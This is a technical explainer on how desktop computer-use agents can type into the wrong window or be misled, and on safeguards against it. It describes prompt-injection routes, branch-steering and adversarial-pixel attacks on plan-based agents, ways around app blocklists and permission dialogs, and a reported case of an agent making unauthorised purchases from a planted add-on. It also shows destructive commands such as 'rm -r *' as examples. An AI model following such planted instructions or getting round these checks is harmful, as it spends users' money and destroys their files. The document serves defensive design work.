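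Frequent confirmations could plausibly lead users to approve actions by habit. In a hypothetical example, an agent that fills in ten forms with 30 actions each would ask 300 times if every action needed approval. At five seconds per answer, the user would spend 25 minutes approving actions such as clicking a button or typing a postcode. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the user would on average approve about a thousand harmless ones before seeing a harmful one. As long as harmful actions are rare, the user would learn that "Allow" is almost always the right answer.

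Confirmation requests can add up quickly. Google's documentation gives clicking to accept a cookie banner as its example of a risky action that needs confirmation, and an agent may encounter a cookie banner on almost every new website. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that the cost advantage of Google's agent depends partly on how often these requests interrupt it.

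Developers let agents ask for approval less often. Anthropic's browser extension has three modes. In the first, Claude asks before each action. In the second, the software automatically reviews each action, blocks unsafe ones and asks the user only when needed. In the third, nothing checks the actions. On the desktop, one approval usually covers an app for the whole session, and Codex users can choose "Always allow".

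NVIDIA objects to letting one approval cover repeated use of any action that would break a coding agent's isolation, such as opening a network connection: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." A similar problem arises when a user approves a chat program so that the agent can read one message, and the approval then covers every message the agent sends that day.

NVIDIA recommends forbidding some actions even if the user approves them, allowing routine work without approval, and asking the user only about the rest. For an agent that types, the harness could block all typing into terminals, allow typing into the ordering program, and ask the user before submitting anything. The user would then answer one question per order instead of 30.

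### Limits by app

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict which apps their desktop agents may type into, but their limits differ. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes three levels of control. Claude can see browsers and trading platforms but can't click or type in them. In terminals and code editors, it can click and scroll but not type or use shortcuts. It has full control in all other apps. Each app's category determines its level, which the user can't change.

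Anthropic describes trading apps as view-only in one place, but *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says that investment and cryptocurrency apps are blocked by default, which is stricter. Either rule prevents Claude from typing into them. The same guide advises users not to give Claude access to banking apps, so the default limits apparently don't cover all banking apps.

Codex can't operate terminal apps, even by clicking. OpenAI names only "terminal apps", so it's unclear whether a code editor with a terminal panel counts. Once the user approves a browser, Codex may use it, including on pages where the user is already signed in. Trading platforms aren't on OpenAI's list of blocked apps. Anthropic's limits are therefore stricter than OpenAI's for online payments but looser for terminals.

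The agent's own software enforces these limits. On macOS, the Accessibility permission still lets that software type into any app, so the protection depends on the software working correctly.

Anthropic's limits also reduce the risk of typing into the wrong window. When Claude takes over the screen, the software hides apps the user hasn't approved. A hidden chat window is much less likely to take focus while Claude is typing an address. This doesn't help if the user has approved both the chat program and the ordering program for the same task, because Claude then has full control of both.

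Blocking an app doesn't stop an agent from affecting it through other apps. NVIDIA's guidance describes how attackers reach a restricted tool through an approved one. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email app opens Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. Claude can't see the Chrome window, but the page still loads. An agent allowed to type into a text editor could also add a command to a shell's startup file. In a code editor, one click on "Run" can start a program.

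The limit on browsers moves some of the risk to Anthropic's Chrome extension. Anthropic wants Claude to use the extension for web tasks, and the extension shares the user's logins. This is still safer than typing blindly into a browser window, because the extension works directly with the page.

### Blocklists on Linux

*codex-computer-use-linux*, the community tool server for Codex, has no control over the desktop comparable to that of the official apps. It has two layers of protection. Written instructions tell the model to refuse work in terminals and anything involving passwords, administrator rights, payments or privacy settings, and code blocks terminals, ChatGPT and Codex when it can identify the active window.

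The written instructions cover more cases, but they work only if the model follows them, and the model is what an attacker is trying to mislead. The description of the typing tool in *codex-computer-use-linux* tells the model never to pass it passwords, payment data or terminal commands. A model following a planted instruction may ignore this, and the description doesn't indicate that the code checks the text for such content.

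A prompt can't change the rules in the tool's code, but the code's "best effort" check works only where the compositor reveals the active window. On Wayland, the compositor can't easily enforce the rule instead, because the tool types through ydotool, whose keystrokes look like hardware input. Refusing to type whenever the tool can't identify the window would be safer, but it would make the tool useless on desktops that hide the active window.

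| Kind of app | Claude | Codex | codex-computer-use-linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminals | Click and scroll only | No access | The code blocks them if it can identify the window |
| Code editors | Click and scroll only | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Browsers | View only | Full use after approval | No stated limit; the model has instructions to refuse payments |
| Trading platforms | View only or no access by default | No stated limit | The model has instructions to refuse payments |
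| Most other apps | Full control after approval | Full use after approval | Full use |

A blocklist also misses any program its author didn't think of, such as a new terminal. A list of permitted windows is safer. Search Engine Journal reports that Google calls a blocklist a good starting point for websites and an allowlist more secure, and the same reasoning applies to windows. A harness that may type only into the ordering program will block typing into the chat window and the terminal, even if it can't recognise them. However, it will also block typing into legitimate windows that nobody listed, such as a file picker that belongs to another program.

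### Withholding Enter

Many of the worst outcomes require Enter, so a harness can prevent them by blocking that key. Anthropic gives developers separate tools for typing text and pressing keys, and developers can withhold either. But withholding the key-pressing tool doesn't fully block Enter, because typing tools also press it when the text contains a line break.

The harness must therefore also filter the text and refuse control characters (codes 0 to 31 and 127), which stand for keys or signals instead of visible symbols. They include the line break, Tab and Escape. With this filter, a stray `rm -r test-orders` would sit on the terminal's command line without running, but the user could still run it later by pressing Enter without looking.

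The filter slows some ordinary work. The agent can't type a note with several lines, and it has to click on each field instead of pressing Tab. Some search boxes have no button, so the user has to press Enter. For a form, the agent can click "Submit", which is better because another program can check the click's position.

Withholding Enter doesn't prevent all harm. Single letters can still act as commands in webmail or Vim, and a web page can still read a field before anyone submits it. Withholding Enter also doesn't block a planted address that has no line break.

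In *codex-computer-use-linux*, the typing tool accepts only plain text up to a maximum length, and a separate tool presses keys from a fixed list. The second tool also accepts Ctrl, Alt and Super as modifiers, so whether it can open a launcher depends on which keys are on the list.

### Typing in short chunks

Checking the focus between chunks of text limits how much can go to the wrong window. We can estimate the time this adds for the 200-character delivery note, typed at 12 milliseconds per character. Each check takes about 20 milliseconds, judging by Khallouki's measurement on Hyprland. For the chance of a focus change, we again assume one change every five minutes.

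| Characters per chunk | Time for all checks | Total typing time | Most characters misdirected after one switch | Chance of a focus change while typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 s | 2.42 s | 200 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.08 s | 2.48 s | 50 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.4 s | 2.8 s | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 4 s | 6.4 s | 1 | 2.1% |

Checking the focus every ten characters seems like a good compromise. It adds less than half a second and limits stray text to a few letters. Checking at every character makes the note take more than twice as long to type, so the focus is more likely to move before the note is finished.

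Short chunks don't protect against wrong text, and even a short chunk can contain a complete command. `rm -r *`, which deletes all the ordinary files and folders in the current folder, has seven characters. Chunking therefore works better when the harness also withholds Enter. It needs a desktop that lets the harness check which window is active.

### Writing the plan before looking at the screen

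An ordinary agent is open to prompt injection at every step, because the model that chooses the next action also reads the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) separate the two jobs. A planner model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent takes any screenshots. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A perception model reads the screen but can only answer the questions in the program.

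Since the planner can't see the screen, it has to prepare for whatever might be there. For the delivery form, the program could go like this:

1. The perception model describes the current screen.
2. Another model call compares the description with a prediction, such as "the delivery form is open", and returns only true or false.
3. If the answer is false, the interpreter follows a branch that opens the form. If it is true, the interpreter continues.
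4. The perception model finds the coordinates of the "Street" field, and the interpreter clicks there.
5. The interpreter types "12 Queen Street", which the planner copied from the user's request.

An instruction in the supplier's notes to open a terminal has no effect on this program, even if the perception model treats the instruction as valid, because the program has no step that opens a terminal. Foerster and colleagues call this control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under which conditions.

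The guarantee covers text that the planner wrote, but not text copied from the screen. If the program uses the perception model to read an order number from the screen and then types it, an attacker who controls the screen can influence what the agent types. Earlier systems of this kind added rules about where data may go. Such rules are difficult to write for a click or a keystroke, whose meaning depends on the window, and Foerster and colleagues left them out.

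The plans average 213 lines, with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches in an older test that used named operations instead of a screen. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that never run.

### How much the agent can still do

Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. This figure comes from 109 tasks, which appear to be the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the protection. The protected version solved 62 of them when it had five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt.

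The lower figure is more relevant to a real desktop, where a user can't let an agent place five orders and keep the correct one. The higher figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works. This assumes that something can pick out the right attempt, and Foerster and colleagues call the figure an upper bound.

The reported gain of up to 19% for small models needs the same caution. UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% without protection and 29.0% with it, but the protected version had three attempts. Both scores also include 30 tasks that count as solved by default. Excluding those, the protected version solved 51 of 339 tasks on its first attempt, while the unprotected version apparently solved about 60. That is a modest loss for a strong guarantee, although both versions solved too few tasks to be very useful as assistants.

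Better planners should improve these results. GPT-5's plans succeeded on 12 of 17 tasks, more than those of any of the eight other planners, while the choice of model to read the screen made little difference. All of these models are now old. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent. A variant that consulted the planner before every step used 29.6 times as many.

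Fixed plans don't suit some tasks, however good the planner is. If the user asks the agent to do what an email says, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. NVIDIA's attack through a bug report exploited this kind of request.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

An attacker can't add a step to a fixed plan, but may be able to choose among its existing steps. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans for web tasks include a routine that finds and closes cookie banners. In the first attack, an advertisement imitates such a banner. The perception model returns the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site.

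Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. One compares the perception model's answer with the page's structure. It stopped the attack when the advertisement was a fixed image, because the structure labelled it as advertising, but failed when the advertisement could contain its own code. The other uses a second model to check the answer, but that model couldn't reliably tell false banners from real ones without also rejecting many harmless actions.

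The second attack slightly changes the pixels of an advertisement so that the perception model returns a plausible explanation and coordinates that suit the attacker. It got past the second-model check even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. That assumption is realistic for cookie banners but much less so for a transfer between two particular accounts.

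These tests ran in a browser and redirected clicks, not typed text. But a misdirected click can move the keyboard focus. If the perception model returned the position of an attacker's field instead of "Street", the next step would type the correct address into the attacker's field. A fixed plan therefore protects much better against typing the wrong text than against typing into the wrong window.

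The planner must also be able to trust everything it reads. Search Engine Journal reports that a security expert in California found unauthorised charges on his credit card. He blamed an add-on that instructed Claude to buy gift accounts with the digital wallet on his computer. It is unclear whether Claude used the keyboard for this. If a planner accepted such an add-on as part of its instructions, the purchase would become part of the plan.

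A plan written in advance could also reduce approval fatigue, because the user can review and approve it once, before the agent acts. Few people would read a plan with 213 lines of code just to have an agent enter a delivery address. The harness could instead show them a list of the strings the agent will type, the window meant for each one, and every press of Enter.

### Protection against the two failures

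| Safeguard | Wrong text | Wrong window | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each string | Good, if the user reads it | None; the delay can make it worse | Approval fatigue |
| User approves the string and its window | Good, if the user reads it | Good, if the harness checks the window before typing | Needs to know the active window; can't stop later focus changes |
| Fixed limits by type of app | Stops commands typed into terminals | Partial; hiding other apps helps | Indirect routes through permitted apps |
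| Blocklist by active window | Stops commands typed into listed terminals | Only for listed apps | Fails if the compositor hides the active window |
| Allowlist by active window | Little within the permitted app | Good between apps | Refuses unlisted but legitimate windows |
| No Enter or control characters | Prevents many commands and submissions | Limits the damage | Single-letter shortcuts still work; slower forms |
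| Short chunks with focus checks | None | Limits how much text goes astray | Extra time; needs to know the active window |
| Plan written before seeing the screen | Strong for text the planner wrote; weak for text copied from the screen | Little | Solves fewer tasks; branch steering |

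## Can an agent operate programs without the user's keyboard focus?

An agent can often work in one program while the user types in another. Some tools send each key to a named program or window, and others change a text field directly without sending any keys. The agent can also have its own keyboard focus, on the user's desktop or on a separate one. All these designs make it less likely that a delivery address ends up in the user's chat window, but they do little against planted text, and most fail with some programs.

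### Keys with an address

In X11, XSendEvent sends a key to a specified window whether or not that window has the focus. The server flags these keys, but a program that doesn't check the flag treats them like any others, according to O'Reilly's *8.4 Sending Events*.

Programs differ in which keystrokes they accept. In an old FreeBSD forum post, *any x11 experts xsendevent xterm no workie*, cracauer@ reported that the editor Emacs accepted keys sent with XSendEvent, while xterm, VMware and Wine ignored them. A user on Xfce's bug tracker wanted to send commands to between four and eight remote sessions at once, but Xfce's terminal responded only after he activated its window. This slowed his scripts and made it unsafe to run them in parallel.

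xdotool can take a window as an argument, but this doesn't guarantee where the text goes. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *key "stuck down" after sendevent*, xdotool uses XSendEvent only if the named window lacks the focus. If the window has the focus, xdotool uses XTEST, whose keys follow the focus. A chat window that comes to the front just after xdotool has chosen XTEST could therefore still receive the text. The thread began with a script that pressed "q" to close a PDF viewer. The viewer sometimes quit before xdotool could release the key, and the next window filled with q's until the user pressed another key.

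macOS can deliver an event to a single process. For keystrokes this works well, according to Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*: they reach that program's event queue and no other. Chrome silently drops clicks sent the same way, and games and drawing programs such as Blender ignore these events altogether. The address also covers a whole program. If the ordering program has two windows open, it decides which of them gets "12 Queen Street".

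On Windows, a tool can post a message to a particular window or, in older programs, to a single control. *Inside Windows computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) lists actions for which this fails, including clicks in Chromium-based programs and on buttons built with the GTK toolkit. For these, the tool has to use the system's ordinary input queue and may have to bring the window to the front.

### Filling in a field without typing

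Most desktop programs publish an accessibility tree, a structured description of their windows and controls that screen readers use. An agent can use it too. In the ordering program, the tree might contain a window called "Supplier Orders", with text fields named "Street" and "Postcode" and a "Submit" button. The harness can then enter the address like this:

1. It finds the "Street" field in the tree.
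2. It asks the program to set the field's text to "12 Queen Street".
3. It reads the field back to check the result.

Each operating system has its own interface for this:

| System | Interface | Setting a field's text | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | AT-SPI | `SetTextContents` | `DoAction` |
| macOS | AXUIElement | `AXUIElementSetAttributeValue` | `AXUIElementPerformAction` |
| Windows | UI Automation | `SetValue` | `Invoke` |

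The call identifies the control, so a change of focus can't send the text to another window. On Linux, the request travels over D-Bus and the program's own toolkit carries it out. Cua, which makes open-source software for computer-use agents, explains in *Linux and Wayland* that the call therefore works on both Wayland and X11, without raising or focusing the window. The harness sends no keys, so a French keyboard layout or a held Ctrl key makes no difference.

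These calls are also easier to supervise than typing. Each call specifies its target, so a harness with a list of permitted windows can check it even on a desktop that hides which window is active. Deskwright's tool for pressing buttons takes the expected name or role of the control and checks it before pressing. This check detects when a button has been replaced, but not when a price displayed beside it has changed.

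### Where the accessibility tree falls short

Chrome, Electron and Qt programs look almost empty in the accessibility tree, according to Deskwright's PyPI page. Many popular chat programs and code editors use Electron. *Inside Linux computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) describes a partial fix. Chromium, on which Chrome and Electron are based, builds its full tree only when the desktop session signals that assistive software is present. Once Cua's driver had set that signal, programs that were already open built their trees too.

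A successful write doesn't prove that the program accepted the text. Web content can return the new value when read back, even if it never applied it, so Cua labels such results "unverifiable". computer-use-linux reads text fields back and reports a mismatch without retrying, according to Glama's directory entry. The tool can't confirm a password, because the field returns only masked characters.

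Terminals accept keystrokes but generally don't offer a text field that other programs can edit. This is inconvenient for an agent that needs a terminal, but useful for safety. If a harness enters text only by setting field values, a mistaken attempt to write `rm -r test-orders` into a terminal should fail. The agent could still do harm by pressing a button, such as "Run" in a code editor.

Games, drawing canvases and remote-desktop windows have no useful accessibility tree. For these, Cua offers an optional extension that finds text and buttons in a screenshot, which takes about 3.5 to 4 seconds on Linux. The agent can use each screenshot for only one click, which it must make within 60 seconds. This limit prevents clicks based on very old screenshots, but Xu measured an average gap of only 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, so most of the changes described earlier would happen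 well within the limit.

### Cua's background driver on X11 and Wayland

Cua Driver combines these methods. It tries an accessibility action first, then input addressed to the background window. In some browsers it can also act on the page directly. If none of these works, the agent can ask for one action in the foreground. The driver then raises the window, sends the input and restores the previous program, and the agent and the user share the keyboard focus while this happens.

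On X11, the driver can click and fill in fields in many programs while the user works elsewhere. Bonacci describes text entry as a collection of special cases for GTK3, GTK4, Qt5 and Tk, some of which need the field to take the focus within its own program. If a toolkit rejects the input, the driver returns an error.

On Wayland, accessibility actions still work in the background, but an ordinary program can't send raw keys to a window that lacks the focus. The driver refuses "rather than risk typing into the wrong app", as Cua puts it. Cua's *Platform support* gives this status for the main compositors:

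| Desktop | Cua's rating | Raw keys to background windows |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME | Supported with limits | Not available; accessibility actions work |
| Sway | Supported with limits | Refused |
| KDE Plasma | Experimental | Refused |
| niri | Supported with limits | No background input |
| Hyprland | Experimental | Possible in some programs, with a plugin |

These ratings come from the maker's own tests. A background test passes if the program's state changed and the focus, window order and pointer did not. A test also passes if the driver correctly refuses to act, so a pass doesn't always mean that the action works.

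Commercial agents work in a similar way on macOS. bridge.surf's *macOS can support two cursors at the same time* describes OpenAI's April 2026 release of computer use in Codex, in which the agent clicked and typed in background windows while the user worked. The second pointer it showed was only a drawing. The developer of *Open Computer Use*, an open-source imitation, credits Codex with showing that accessibility functions are enough to operate background windows. In that tool, even a request to press Enter specifies the program that should receive it.

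### A second keyboard focus on the same desktop

Wayland lets a desktop have more than one seat. *Introducing Musa, a multiseat Wayland compositor* (2024) explains that each seat has its own pointer, keyboard focus and clipboard. An agent with its own seat could type into the order form while the user's keyboard focus stays on the chat window.

The Wayland extension documented in wayland.app's *Transient seat* lets an agent operate programs through a virtual keyboard without the user's keyboard focus. The harness asks the compositor for a new seat, which the compositor can refuse. If it agrees, it returns the seat's name, and the harness creates its virtual keyboard on that seat instead of the user's. When the harness gives up the seat, the compositor removes it. Of the 21 compositors in the support table, only Sway, river and Jay offer the extension.

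Programs also have to support a second keyboard, and many don't. In *State of multi-player Wayland*, blinry tested several by hand. The compositors Sway and Weston kept a separate focus for each seat. The terminal Alacritty accepted keys from every seat, but Kitty accepted them from only one. Firefox detected only the seats that existed when it started, and Chromium ignored additional seats.

Cua found similar gaps with its Hyprland plugin, which adds two seats for agents. GTK programs accept keys from these seats while in the background. Qt 6 programs accept clicks but discard the keys, because Qt passes keys only to the user's active window. Chromium and Electron connect only to the user's seat, so the plugin can't reach them.

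On X11, an older feature called Multi-Pointer X does much the same. *UI Act*, an agent for Linux desktops, uses it to work alongside the user with its own mouse and keyboard.

A separate seat prevents the user's clicks from redirecting the agent's text, but the agent's own focus can still move to the wrong window. If the agent misses the order form and clicks on a terminal instead, it will type the address into the terminal.

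### A hidden desktop for the agent

The agent can also have a whole desktop to itself, with a second compositor that draws to memory instead of a monitor. *kwin-mcp*, a tool server for KDE Plasma 6, starts one for each session and separates it from the user's desktop in three layers:

- **A private D-Bus session bus.** Programs in the hidden session find their own accessibility service and portals there. The agent's search for a "Submit" button therefore won't return one from the user's browser.
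- **A virtual display.** A second copy of KWin draws the agent's windows, so none of them appear on the user's screen or take the focus from the user's work.
- **Separate input.** kwin-mcp sends keys through libei to the second KWin only. The user's windows receive nothing from the agent, and the user's typing doesn't reach the agent's windows.

The private bus matters because programs on the ordinary session bus may be able to control the desktop without going through the portal's permission dialog. According to Deskwright's developer, GNOME's internal remote-control interface lets any program on the session bus use it without asking the user. kwin-mcp is advertised as avoiding permission dialogs by calling a private KWin interface. If these descriptions are right, unsandboxed programs can bypass the portal on both GNOME and KDE, and the dialog protects against malware much less than it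 appears to.

Yoo writes in *Building an MCP Server for Linux Desktop GUI Automation on Wayland* that he chose KWin because he knew of no other compositor with such an interface. GNOME's compositor makes similar tools possible. Deskwright's headless mode starts a second GNOME session with its own bus and runtime directory, and the testing tool *waydriver* also runs a hidden GNOME compositor.

A hidden GNOME session uses about 205 MB of memory, little enough to give each agent, or even each program, its own desktop. Deskwright allows four sessions at once by default and does not start another if memory is short.

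### What a hidden desktop still shares

kwin-mcp's three layers don't include the user's files. Unless the user turns on an option called `isolate_home`, programs in the hidden session use the real home folder. If the agent typed `rm -r test-orders` into a terminal there, it would delete the user's folder just as it would on the visible desktop.

The option creates a temporary home folder and points programs to it. This normally keeps them away from the user's settings, but the programs still run under the same account, so a command with the full path to the real folder would presumably still work.

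kwin-mcp also leaves the runtime directory shared, because the Wayland socket is there. On most distributions, that directory also contains the connections to the user's real desktop and session bus. A malicious program in the hidden session could probably use them to get out. Deskwright's separate runtime directory makes this less likely to happen by accident, but a program under the same account could look for the original one.

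The hidden session normally has the same network connection too, so an agent signed in to the supplier's site can place an order from there. In that respect the hidden desktop is slightly worse than the visible one, because the user won't see the wrong window come to the front.

Focus can also move between the agent's own windows. If the order form and a terminal are both open in the hidden session, a dialog or a missed click can still send text to the wrong window. Running each program in a separate session would prevent most of these errors, though a program can still open a dialog that takes focus.

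### Containers and virtual machines

A container limits what the agent's programs can reach, as well as what they can type into. They can access only the files that someone has put into the container or shared with it. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so a program would also have to break through the virtualisation software to reach the user's computer. According to its project page, Cua offers both containers and virtual machines through one programming interface, and its Spaces app gives agents full macOS or Linux desktops.

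In a fresh virtual machine with no shared folders, `rm -r test-orders` can't delete any of the user's own files, and the user can restore an earlier copy of the machine if the agent breaks something. Restoring it doesn't undo an order the agent has placed or a message it has sent. If the user signs in to a supplier's account inside the machine, the agent can use that account, and so can an attacker whose instructions the agent follows.

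The virtual machine's network access should therefore be limited too. An agent that only fills in orders could have access to only the supplier's site. This would stop a planted command from downloading malware from another site, but it wouldn't prevent a wrong order.

The isolation also hinders legitimate work. On Linux, Anthropic's desktop app runs its Cowork tasks in a virtual machine, according to the PyPI page. Deskwright can't reach the user's desktop from there, so its developer tells people to run it from Claude Code instead.

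### The case for the real session

Many users want an agent because it can use what is already on their desktop, such as a signed-in mail account, an ordering program that is already set up, or a half-finished document. Bonacci has his agent send messages, check his calendar and find tracking numbers in email. An agent in an empty virtual machine can do none of this until he gives it access to his accounts, and that access removes much of the protection the virtual machine provided.

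Bonacci's view changed once agents could act in the background. Cua used to recommend virtual machines and containers and advised against installing its software on a user's own desktop, because the user and the agent had to share one pointer, one keyboard and one focused window. Background control made that objection much weaker, but the danger to accounts and files remained because the agent had the same access to them as before.

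Old business software can also be hard to move to another computer, because it may be licensed for only one or depend on a device connected to it. When an agent gets stuck, a user can take over immediately if the window is on the same desktop.

The choice can reasonably depend on the task. For a short form in a program with a good accessibility tree, setting the fields in the user's real session is convenient and avoids the focus problem. A long job that reads unfamiliar web pages belongs in a virtual machine with one account signed in. If the supplier allows it, that should be a separate account with a spending limit, to cap how much money a mistake can lose.

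### Permission to type into one window

A compositor could let users limit an agent's typing to one window, much as the portal already lets them share the picture of one window. The virtual keyboard protocol doesn't support this because a program creates the keyboard for a seat rather than for a window, according to wayland.app.

Parts of the mechanism needed for this exist. Hyprland's `sendshortcut` command sends a key combination to a named window, but any program that can run the command can name any window. Cua's experimental compositor delivers raw keys to individual windows, but only for programs that run inside it. On Hyprland, Cua's driver checks before every action that the target window belongs to the intended program. Cua says general support on Hyprland still needs "an accepted input and permission design".

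The simplest version of such a permission would use the compositor check described earlier and discard the agent's keys whenever another window has the focus. Programs wouldn't need to change, because they would still receive keys only when they have the focus. The agent would have to stop whenever the user switched to another window, but the rest of the address would be discarded instead of reaching a customer.

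A more ambitious version would deliver keys to the permitted window even in the background, so that the user could keep working. Toolkits would have to change too, because a program may discard a key the compositor delivers if its window isn't active, as Cua found with Qt.

The compositor would also need a rule for new windows. If the ordering program opens a dialog about an unsaved change, the agent may need to answer it, but a file picker may belong to a different program. Asking the user again for every new window would be the safest default, but it would bring back the problem of too many prompts. Allowing dialogs that the program attaches to the permitted window seems a fair compromise.

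Granting permission by window can also give the agent too much access. An agent allowed to type into a code editor could also type into its terminal panel, and one allowed to use a browser window could use every tab in it. The user would therefore need to open the supplier's site in a browser profile that isn't signed in to anything else.
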